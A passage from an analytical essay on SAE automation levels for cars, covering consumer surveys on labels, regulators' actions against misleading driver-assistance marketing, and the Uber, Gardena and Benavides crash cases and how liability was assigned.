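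Decades of research and both NTSB investigations provide good evidence of foreseeability, but the evidence that the levels caused the crashes is much weaker. As Canellas and Haga acknowledge, J3016 "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". It describes what the driver of a Level 2 car has to do, but does not claim that people do it well or that a car that relies on them to do it is safe. Tesla could have built the same system if the levels had never existed, and it could have added a camera or restricted the roads where the system worked without changing its level.

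Regulators can still use a descriptive scale as a reason to do less. NHTSA's 2016 policy gave performance guidance for Levels 3 to 5 but none written specifically for Level 2, and its discussion of operational design domains also focused on the higher levels. The NTSB objected that operating limits matter just as much at Level 2, where the systems have more of them. By dividing its guidance this way, NHTSA paid less attention to the cars whose drivers had to compensate for the most limitations. Canellas and Haga's argument is more convincing as a criticism of how NHTSA used the levels than of J3016 itself.

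Koopman also argues that a car that does only what J3016 requires for Level 2 or 3 is unlikely to be safe, but that manufacturers can add what is missing. Level 2 needs driver monitoring that works in practice, but monitoring is described as useful but optional in J3016. In 2021 he thought it was too early to say whether tracking drivers' eyes and facial expressions would be enough.

He describes three options for Level 3. The first is to monitor users well enough to ensure that they can step in, although this is harder when they have no driving to do. The second is to have the car detect every relevant fault itself and always be able to stop in its lane, and to use it only where such a stop is acceptably safe. That is plausible in a slow traffic jam, but where traffic moves at 130 km/h, a stopped car is a serious hazard to the vehicles behind it. The third is a car that can always reach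 a minimal risk condition without help, which would make it Level 4.

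## What buyers and the public took the levels to mean

J3016 specifies for engineers exactly what the person in a Level 2 or Level 3 car must do, but few buyers read it. They learn about a car from its name, its advertising and the salesperson, and sometimes from a level number quoted without its conditions. Surveys have found plenty of confusion about what an automated car does and what its driver must do. But most tested names and definitions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the level numbers.

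### A ladder with Level 5 at the top

Some social scientists who study the industry argue that the numbering itself is misleading. Grades from 0 to 5 make it look as if automation advances in equal steps, each step replaces some human work, and development ends when the machine does everything. Level 5 then becomes the obvious goal, although these critics doubt that any car could drive everywhere. A car that can drive in Phoenix might be unable to drive in Rome or New Delhi. SAE has said since 2018 that the levels are nominal, meaning that the numbers only label categories, but most people read numbers as a ranking.

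The critics also object that a level hides the conditions a system depends on. Developers described both Waymo's minivans in Arizona and a low-speed shuttle at Heathrow Airport as Level 4. The minivans shared public roads with ordinary traffic, while the shuttle ran on its own infrastructure away from the public. A city deciding whether to allow either one would need to know about the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. J3016 covers these conditions in the operational design domain, which people tend to leave out when they quote a level. The critics would describe the conditions first and drop the numbers. They also think the levels draw attention to sensors and computing power and away from better-equipped roads, which might do as much to make automated driving work.

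Two statements by John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, show how this can confuse people. In 2017 he told technology conferences that "fully self-driving cars are here." A year later, he told a *Wall Street Journal* panel that the industry might never reach Level 5 and that autonomy would always have "some constraint on it". The statements are consistent under J3016, since a Level 4 car does all the driving within its domain. But SAE reserves the word "full" for Level 5, and someone who heard only the first statement had no reason to suspect a limit.

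SAE argues that the levels give people a shared vocabulary, which they need even to disagree. Under J3016, a full description includes both the level and the domain, so the standard is hardly to blame when people say "Level 4" without giving the domain. The levels have also been useful to the industry's opponents. In a letter asking the California DMV to act against Tesla's marketing, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018) pointed out that Autopilot, despite its name, was "only capable of SAE Level 2 automation". Without an agreed scale, they would first have had to argue about what "Autopilot" ought to mean.

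That is a good reason for specialists to keep the definitions, but a weaker one for using the numbers to inform the public, who usually hear them without the conditions. People inside the industry also treat the levels as a ladder. In 2022 Koopman expected carmakers to describe their plans as a climb from Level 2 to Level 3 and then Level 4, and called this a common mistake.

### A survey of the SAE terms

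In July 2018 MIT's AgeLab, working with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, tested whether plainer language would help. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) reports answers from 292 experienced drivers, of whom 111 saw SAE's terms and definitions and 181 saw one of three sets of alternative terms with simpler definitions.

For each of six types of automation, participants ticked the tasks they would still have to perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They scored a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank. The researchers then compared the SAE term for each type with the best-scoring alternative.

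| SAE term | Best alternative | Which one people understood better |
|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (Level 0) | Intervention technology | SAE term |
| Driver assistance (Level 1) | Assisted driving | Alternative |
| Partial driving automation (Level 2) | Supervised driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional driving automation (Level 3) | Self-driving test vehicle | Alternative |
| High driving automation (Level 4) | Conditional self-driving | SAE term |
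| Full driving automation (Level 5) | Driverless | No significant difference |

The alternatives did better in two comparisons and worse in two. Overall understanding was poor, with an average score of 2.77 out of 5, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each box.

The Level 3 result is weaker evidence for plain language than it looks, because the two descriptions had different correct answers. The professional supervisor of a "self-driving test vehicle" must monitor the road, but a Level 3 user does not have to.

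Some of the mistakes were also harmless. Of the six alternatives in the table, "conditional self-driving", which does all the driving in limited conditions, such as on motorways, had the lowest score, 1.62. The correct answer was "none of these", so people lost points by assigning themselves tasks that the car would perform. They may have been thinking of the rest of the trip, when they would have to drive. A buyer who makes this mistake may undervalue the car, but is unlikely to stop watching the road too soon.

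People did best at the two ends of the scale, so Seppelt and colleagues suggest telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". "Driving" would cover every system that expects someone in the driver's seat. The scheme's simplicity is appealing, but the survey did not test it, and it would work badly for Level 3. A commuter watching a film in a traffic jam would be classed as "driving", which is cautious but wouldn't make clear when it is acceptable to look away.

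The participants were not typical of the public either. The researchers recruited them through university websites, and their average age was over 60. They saw SAE terms such as "high driving automation" without the level numbers, so the survey could not test the claim that the numbers make the levels look like steps on a ladder.

### What a brand name does

The evidence on brand names is stronger. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. The institute asked them what they thought would be safe while using one of five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

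All five systems were Level 2, so the level cannot explain the difference. But the survey measured first impressions, and owners have also seen the manual, the warnings and how the car behaves.

A 2022 IIHS study surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were also more likely to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.

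"ProPILOT" sounds at least as capable as "Super Cruise", yet its users were much more cautious, so the names probably do not explain these results. A more likely explanation is that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and ProPILOT Assist did not, although the three groups of owners may have differed in other ways. Names appear to shape what people expect before they use a system, while its design and their own experience matter more afterwards.

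None of these surveys isolated the effect of the level number. Researchers could do that by describing the same system to three groups, as "Level 2" to one, as "Level 2+" to another and without a label to the third, then asking each group what the driver may do.

### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with automated vehicles, introduced the term "autonowashing" in a 2020 paper of that name. It means making unverified or misleading claims about how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. Dixon modelled the term on "greenwashing", which means making a product seem less harmful to the environment than it is.

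The definition of autonowashing concerns supervision, so an advertisement can qualify even if the car really does everything shown. For example, real footage of a car steering itself around a bend misrepresents the driver's job if the person behind the wheel is chatting to a passenger in the back. An accurate "Level 2" label in the small print would not correct that impression for viewers who don't know what Level 2 requires.

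Koopman describes a television advertisement in which drivers sing and clap while the car steers. Koopman does not think hands-free driving is inherently unsafe, but argues that a company advertising it should have data showing that a clapping driver could still respond to the system's worst error. After a crash, the company should not blame the driver for clapping. This test is useful because it compares the advertisement with evidence about drivers, which an automation level does not provide.

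### California's case against Tesla

Five years after the consumer groups' letter, the California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The accusations covered marketing since May 2021, mostly on Tesla's website (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed to complete trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

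Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had let the company use them for years. It also invoked its constitutional right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It is fair to criticize the DMV for the delay, but the delay doesn't affect whether the names misled buyers.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found against Tesla that November. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

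On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalties. It put the suspension of the manufacturing licence permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the dealer suspension, according to the California DMV's notice *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026).

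The DMV reasoned that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when the advertisements appeared or since. Tesla could not easily dispute this, because its lawyers had told the same agency that the software was Level 2, which meant its customers' cars did not need testing permits.

Tesla has nevertheless sued to overturn the decision. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla mainly argues that the DMV offered no evidence that any California consumer was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without repeated warnings that they need supervision.

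The first argument has some merit, because surveys of drivers in general do not show what Tesla's customers in California believed. The second is weaker, because a warning that contradicts a product's name proves that the company disclosed the truth, but not that buyers gave the warning more weight than the name. The Autopilot users in the 2022 IIHS study had presumably seen such warnings many times, yet about four in ten were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving. The share was even higher among Super Cruise users, so the name "Autopilot" is unlikely to be the only cause.

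Evidence about individual buyers has also been the main obstacle in a separate lawsuit by Tesla customers, who say the company misled them by claiming on its website that cars sold since October 2016 contained all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class, because they could not show that every member had seen the claim (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. A level label would not have helped these buyers much, since a car can be Level 2 today and still come with a promise of a higher level later.

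In Europe, Tesla gave up the name without a court case. Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version of the system in April 2026 and announced that a vehicle with "FSD Supervised" was "not self-driving", contradicting the product's name. In October Tesla began calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name in the United States (Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026)). Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name somewhat misleading because the software does not perform the whole driving task. After the change, he promised to support approval across Europe (凤凰网's *特斯拉将欧洲FSD更名为Tesla Assisted Driving 此前遭德国交通部反对* (2026)). Tesla evidently valued market access more than the name. Britain has instead legislated for marketing offences.

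### "Level 2+" and "Level 2.99999"

Companies have also added plus signs to the level numbers. "Level 2+" usually means a Level 2 system that does more than follow a lane, such as changing lanes or taking motorway exits. "Level 2++" often means one that also handles city streets. Neither term has an official definition, so each company can choose its own.

Sixth Tone found labels in Chinese marketing such as "L2+++" and "L2.99999…", which imply that a car is almost at Level 3. These labels are the best evidence that sellers expect buyers to see the levels as a rising scale, because a decimal makes no sense if the numbers only name different kinds of system.

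SAE forbids fractional labels such as "Level 2.99999" because they make the driver's role unclear, though that role is the same as in any other Level 2 car.

Koopman agrees that "Level 2+" is a made-up marketing term, but argues in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* that it should have a formal definition because companies will use it with or without SAE's approval. Koopman would reserve it for cars that can turn at a junction or take a motorway exit, so changing lanes would not be enough.

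Koopman sets the boundary there because these systems are harder to supervise. Their drivers have to watch the road and guess what the car has detected. If a fire engine has stopped on the motorway ahead, the driver must decide how long to wait for the car to brake before intervening. On a turn across oncoming traffic, the car may already have accelerated by the time the driver realises the gap is too small. Koopman expects regulating these cars to matter more for safety over the next decade than regulating driverless taxis, because these cars are already on the road.

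SAE and Koopman are both right, but they are thinking of different readers. The driver's duty is the same with or without the plus sign, as SAE says, but it becomes harder to perform, as Koopman says, which gives regulators a reason to treat these systems separately. But a buyer who sees "2+" in a brochure could easily take it as permission to relax, the opposite of what Koopman intends. Lawmakers could adopt the category under a name that carmakers would be less keen to advertise.

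### China's limits on advertising

On 16 April 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned nearly 60 representatives of the car industry. In a public statement, the ministry told them to test their systems thoroughly, define the limits clearly and inform consumers without exaggeration, according to Xiao (2025), in *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*.

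The better-known list of forbidden words comes from press accounts of the meeting, not from the ministry's official statement. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) reported a ban on "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, based on a transcript that one attendee confirmed. China Daily described a photograph of the minutes, widely shared on social media, that also ruled out "high-level smart driving". The accounts agree well enough to show what the ministry wanted.

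InsideEVs reports that carmakers also had to refer to each system by its level of assisted driving and stop advertising features as "beta", a word for unfinished software that users help to test. The reason for the "beta" ban was that the public should not be testing cars, and any public trials should go through official channels. California's dispute over customers who supervise unfinished software concerns the same problem.

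The next day, the Ministry of Public Security warned that some drivers were sleeping, eating or using their phones while relying on driver assistance. It said companies could be fined five to ten times what they had spent on a misleading advertisement. Sellers had also contributed to the problem in person. Sixth Tone describes a salesperson for Aito, a Chinese car brand, who let go of the wheel during a demonstration the previous September and collided with a bus.

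Requiring carmakers to state the level replaces vague brand language with a defined term, but this helps little if they can add decimals to it. China has since issued a mandatory safety standard, effective 1 January 2027, for combined driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems. According to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026), the standard is expected to stop carmakers from competing over labels such as "L2.5" and "L2.9", which buyers had to take on trust.

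The standard divides these systems into three types: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted. The last follows a planned route and largely matches what Koopman would call Level 2+. As Koopman proposed, China has given the most capable driver assistance its own category, but it still classes the system as assistance and names it after what the car does rather than adding a plus sign. Manufacturers will also have to meet requirements for user instructions and training, so buyers will no longer depend only on the label to understand the system.

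## Who courts and prosecutors held responsible, 2018 to 2026

After three fatal crashes in the United States, one in 2018 and two in 2019, prosecutors or jurors had to decide who was responsible when a car had been steering itself. In Arizona and California, prosecutors won convictions against the people behind the wheel. A Florida jury also put most of the fault on the driver, but it ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

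### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person inside. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes on a mapped test route, and the car was travelling at roughly 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit.

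The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept its speed |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | No response to her |
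| 2.6 | A bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | No response to her |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the wheel |

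The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. In an emergency that called for hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't signal that it had begun, so Vasquez got her first alert a fifth of a second before the collision. If the system could no longer prevent a crash within its braking limits, it did not brake hard to make the impact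 less severe.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with the braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed considerably.

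### The safety driver and the company

Vasquez's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, but her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the phone. She glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity.

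According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

It also found that Uber had made such a failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining driver had to log events on the tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks they did make caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew about the problem. It had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

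Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages, and the NTSB does not assign legal blame, so prosecutors had to decide for themselves whether to bring charges. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She sent the case back for further review of possible charges against Vasquez and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's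 seat would have seen. Polk wrote in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

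### A moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

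Vasquez was certainly the nearest human, but she had some control, since she could have prevented the crash by doing her job. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of watching a reliable machine, the problem Bainbridge had described in 1983. But Vasquez started a television show, which is different from losing concentration after watching the road attentively for a long time. A safety driver who was looking at the road and reacted half a second too late would fit Elish's description much better.

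Uber controlled nearly everything else. Vasquez had no say in its decisions to put only one operator in the car and to disable the Volvo's own automatic braking. A second operator might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away, and the Volvo's brakes might have stopped the car while Vasquez was still looking down.

The term therefore fits the criminal outcome better than the crash. Vasquez was at fault and prosecuting her was defensible, but prosecuting only her resembles a moral crumple zone, because several of the failures were Uber's. There may have been good legal reasons for this, since it is harder to prove that a corporation committed a crime than to show that it was badly run. Polk did not give the reasons in her letter, so it is impossible to judge whether Uber avoided charges because of the law, because of the evidence or because a distracted driver was easier to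 prosecute. Uber still had to settle and lost its test programme, so Vasquez did not take all the blame.

### The Tesla driver in Gardena

In December 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot killed two people in Gardena, California. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded no contest (accepting a conviction without admitting guilt) and avoided jail.

Widen and Koopman compare the case with Vasquez's. The Tesla system was Level 2 and Uber described its own as Level 4, but prosecutors argued in both cases that the person behind the wheel was ultimately responsible for safety, even though the automation was steering, braking and controlling the speed. Widen and Koopman accept that this is consistent with the limited case law. They criticize prosecutors for ignoring automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, when deciding to bring charges. Complacency may still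 have helped both drivers avoid jail.

A driver's complacency is a better argument for a lighter sentence than for an acquittal. The safety of a Level 2 car depends on the driver's supervision, and if complacency were a complete excuse, nobody would be criminally responsible for that supervision. Complacency is also a reason to examine the role of the company that designed the supervision task.

### Benavides v. Tesla

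On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

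McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road;
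- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The jury saw internal company evidence and heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product, used in a foreseeable way, was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unsafe. Under both tests, courts judge a 2019 car by what engineers knew in 2019.

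Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal say the car passes both tests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three features were not standard in 2019, so buyers would not have expected them, and that braking for objects outside the lane could have made the car stop for phantom threats. It adds that no car at the time would have prevented the crash, because McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver assistance. On the warnings, it argues that everybody knows driving without looking is dangerous.

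The point about the accelerator is serious because McGee was controlling the speed himself, and so doing more of the driving than a Level 2 system requires. The reply about geofencing is less persuasive. The NTSB had recommended this kind of restriction in 2017, after Joshua Brown's death, so Tesla knew of the hazard, whatever its competitors were selling. Geofencing might also have changed McGee's behaviour, since a driver who knows that no system is helping is less likely to go looking for a phone. This is a guess about one man's thinking, however, and the jury gave only a single figure, 33%, so it is unclear how much weight it gave each theory.

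### The award and the appeal

The jury put the total harm at about $129 million. Tesla owes 33% of that, or $42.6 million, which Insurance Journal (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The driver's 67% share does not reduce the punitive damages, because the jury imposed them on Tesla alone.

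The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. She had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

On 9 July 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a brief supporting Tesla, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined it. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they wanted it to remove the punitive damages or apply a Florida law that caps them at three times the compensatory damages.

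| | Jury's award | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share of compensatory damages | $42.6 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $127.8 million |
| Total | $242.6 million | $170.4 million |

The cap would save Tesla about $72 million if it were based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Based on the full $129 million, the cap would be three times that amount, or $387 million, and the jury's award would be well within it.

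WLF (2026), a legal group that also filed a brief for Tesla, argues that no punitive damages are available because Tesla followed industry standards and the driver was mainly at fault. In a similar case, the estate of Jeremy Banner, who died in another 2019 Autopilot crash, accused Tesla of overstating what the system could do. A Florida state appeals court had already ruled that the jury in that case could not consider punitive damages, EVMagz reported. The Banner and Benavides cases both concerned Level 2 systems from the same company in the same state, so the automation level cannot explain the different results.

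The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the Benavides appeal as pending. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

### What Mercedes-Benz promised

Mercedes-Benz took a different public position from Tesla on its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. MacRae and Khan report that the company said it would take responsibility if the system failed, but not if the driver had failed in a duty of care. In the same publication, the analyst Jeremy Carlson says that Volvo and Mercedes had accepted liability more openly than other carmakers, and that the duty-of-care exception makes any eventual judgment much harder.

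The exception matters whenever a handover goes wrong. Mercedes and the driver could disagree about whether the driver took over too slowly or the request came too late, and a court could not settle that from the promise alone.

The promise also adds less to the law than it seems to, because product liability applies with or without it. A clear public commitment might discourage the company from contesting a claim, which would help an injured person. But it cannot protect the driver from prosecution. As Widen and Koopman put it, Mercedes does not set the limits of criminal law through an owner's manual or a press release. A court could still hold a Level 3 driver responsible for what the car did while the system was engaged. Only lawmakers can rule that out, as Britain's have done for some offences.

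Carlson says that many carmakers had Level 3 systems that could drive at up to 130 km/h, but that some would not sell them while the liability rules were unclear.

The new S-Class does not include Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes's promise covered. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes is shifting in the United States to a hands-off system marketed as "Level 2++", starting with selected users in California in December 2026. The new system covers far more roads than Drive Pilot did and can drive through city junctions. But the driver must watch the road throughout, which puts the customer in the same position as McGee and the Gardena driver. The promise now matters mainly to people who already own a car with Drive Pilot.

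### How much the level mattered

| Crash | Level by design intent | What the person had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg | 4, in testing | Watch the road constantly | Safety driver convicted; company not charged |
| Gardena | 2 | Watch the road constantly | Driver convicted |
| Benavides | 2 | Watch the road constantly | Driver 67% at fault; Tesla 33% |

Prosecutors relied on the driver's job of watching the road, which was the same in these cases even though the automation level differed. Uber required Vasquez to watch the road, and Tesla required it of the Gardena driver in its manual. In both criminal cases the driver's conduct mattered most, and the design of the system was at best a reason for leniency.

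*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, shows how a wrong automation level could mislead a court. It classes the Uber car as Level 3 and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. At Level 3, Vasquez would have had a very good defence, because she would have been allowed to look away until the car alerted her, which it did 0.2 seconds before the impact. But the NTSB put the intended level at 4, and Uber's instructions required her to watch the road at any level.

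Autopilot's Level 2 classification helped Tesla to some extent in Benavides. The Chamber argues in its brief that drivers knew they had to supervise Autopilot, which is the driver's role at Level 2, and the jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee. But it did not accept that his duty to supervise ended Tesla's responsibility. The rest of the case was about design, warnings and marketing, all of which can differ between two Level 2 cars.

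None of the three cases involved a finished Level 3 car. The level ought to matter more in such a car, because the manufacturer tells the user that they may look away. A prosecutor would find it harder to call a person reckless for watching a film on the car's own screen.

### A duty of care for the computer

Product liability cases like Benavides are slow and expensive. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and the plaintiffs had to argue over which features a 2019 car should have had. Widen and Koopman's "Computer Driver" proposal would avoid much of this. The computer would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach. The injured person would not have to find the fault in the software or suggest a better design.

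In the Herzberg crash, for example, an attentive person would have had at least two seconds to react and would probably have braked. The computer did not brake, so it breached the duty of care. The jury would not need to understand why the software kept changing how it classified a bicycle.

Liability is harder to assign when a Level 3 car hands control back to the driver. Widen and Koopman ask whether the driver should be liable immediately after a request to take over, or only after a grace period such as the ten seconds in the UN regulation. Even ten seconds might be too short if the car has already created a situation from which no driver could recover. A fixed period would give drivers and manufacturers certainty, while a flexible one would be fairer to drivers in that position.

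One objection is that the human standard can be too lenient on a machine with better sensors. Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while still rounding a bend. The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. Holding the computer to a human standard would ignore its extra 1.7 seconds. Courts could address this by treating human care as a minimum.

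Manufacturers are more likely to complain that the standard is too strict. An automated car might crash less often than people do but still occasionally make a mistake that no person would. Under the proposal, its maker would pay for each of those mistakes, which could delay a technology that saves lives overall. The Chamber makes a similar argument in its brief against the Benavides verdict, calling such liability an "innovation tax". But the law already treats people this way, since a driver with thirty years of safe driving still has to pay for one careless turn. The maker of a safer fleet should also have fewer claims to pay.

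The proposal works less well for driver assistance. A Level 2 system relies on a person to catch what it misses, so holding it to the standard of a complete driver would make almost every miss negligent. In McGee's case, courts would still need rules for dividing fault between the person and the company. A civil duty of care would have changed little for Vasquez, since prosecutors charged her long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

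## Driving rules that assign duties without level numbers, 2018 to 2026

American courts have had to decide after each crash how much they could fairly expect of the person behind the wheel, whereas Britain has tried to settle this in advance with a 2024 statute. Without using SAE levels, the statute sets out when someone in the driving seat stops being responsible for the driving and when they become responsible again.

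The statute grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms. Between November 2018 and December 2020 they published three consultation papers, received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings. They made their recommendations in *Automated Vehicles* (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2022).

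### From SAE levels to a legal test

The Commissions used SAE's vocabulary in their consultation and kept much of it, including "dynamic driving task" and "operational design domain", but they did not tie their recommendations to a level. They called the legal threshold "self-driving", partly because SAE does not use that term, which left the law free to define it.

Respondents to the consultation wanted a clear line between systems that need a person's attention and systems that do not. They pointed out that people find it harder to watch a task than to do it, a "problem of passivity" that Bainbridge had described in 1983. The Law Commissions concluded that people whose attention has drifted "should not be held accountable for failing to notice problems".

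Under their test, a feature is self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. It may still issue a transition demand, on three conditions:

- the signal must be clear and reach several senses, with vibration as well as sound and light, so that a deaf user looking away from the console will notice it;
- the user must have enough time to understand the situation;
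- the car must reduce the danger if the user doesn't take over, at a minimum by making a controlled stop in its lane.

The Commissions also rejected any duty to act without a demand. That rules out requiring users to respond to a burst tyre (as in J3016), "obvious circumstances" (as in German law) or emergency vehicles (as in French law). The Commissions thought this was too much to expect of someone who had been told not to pay attention. Even alert drivers often fail to control a car after a blowout, and a user may be deaf or listening to loud music when a siren approaches.

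The Commissions said the system does not have to cope with events as unlikely as a meteor strike or a plane landing on the motorway. Floods and emergency vehicles are common enough that the system must recognise when it cannot handle them, then issue a demand or stop safely.

A feature can therefore be Level 3 and still fail the British test.

| Question | SAE Level 3 | British approach |
|---|---|---|
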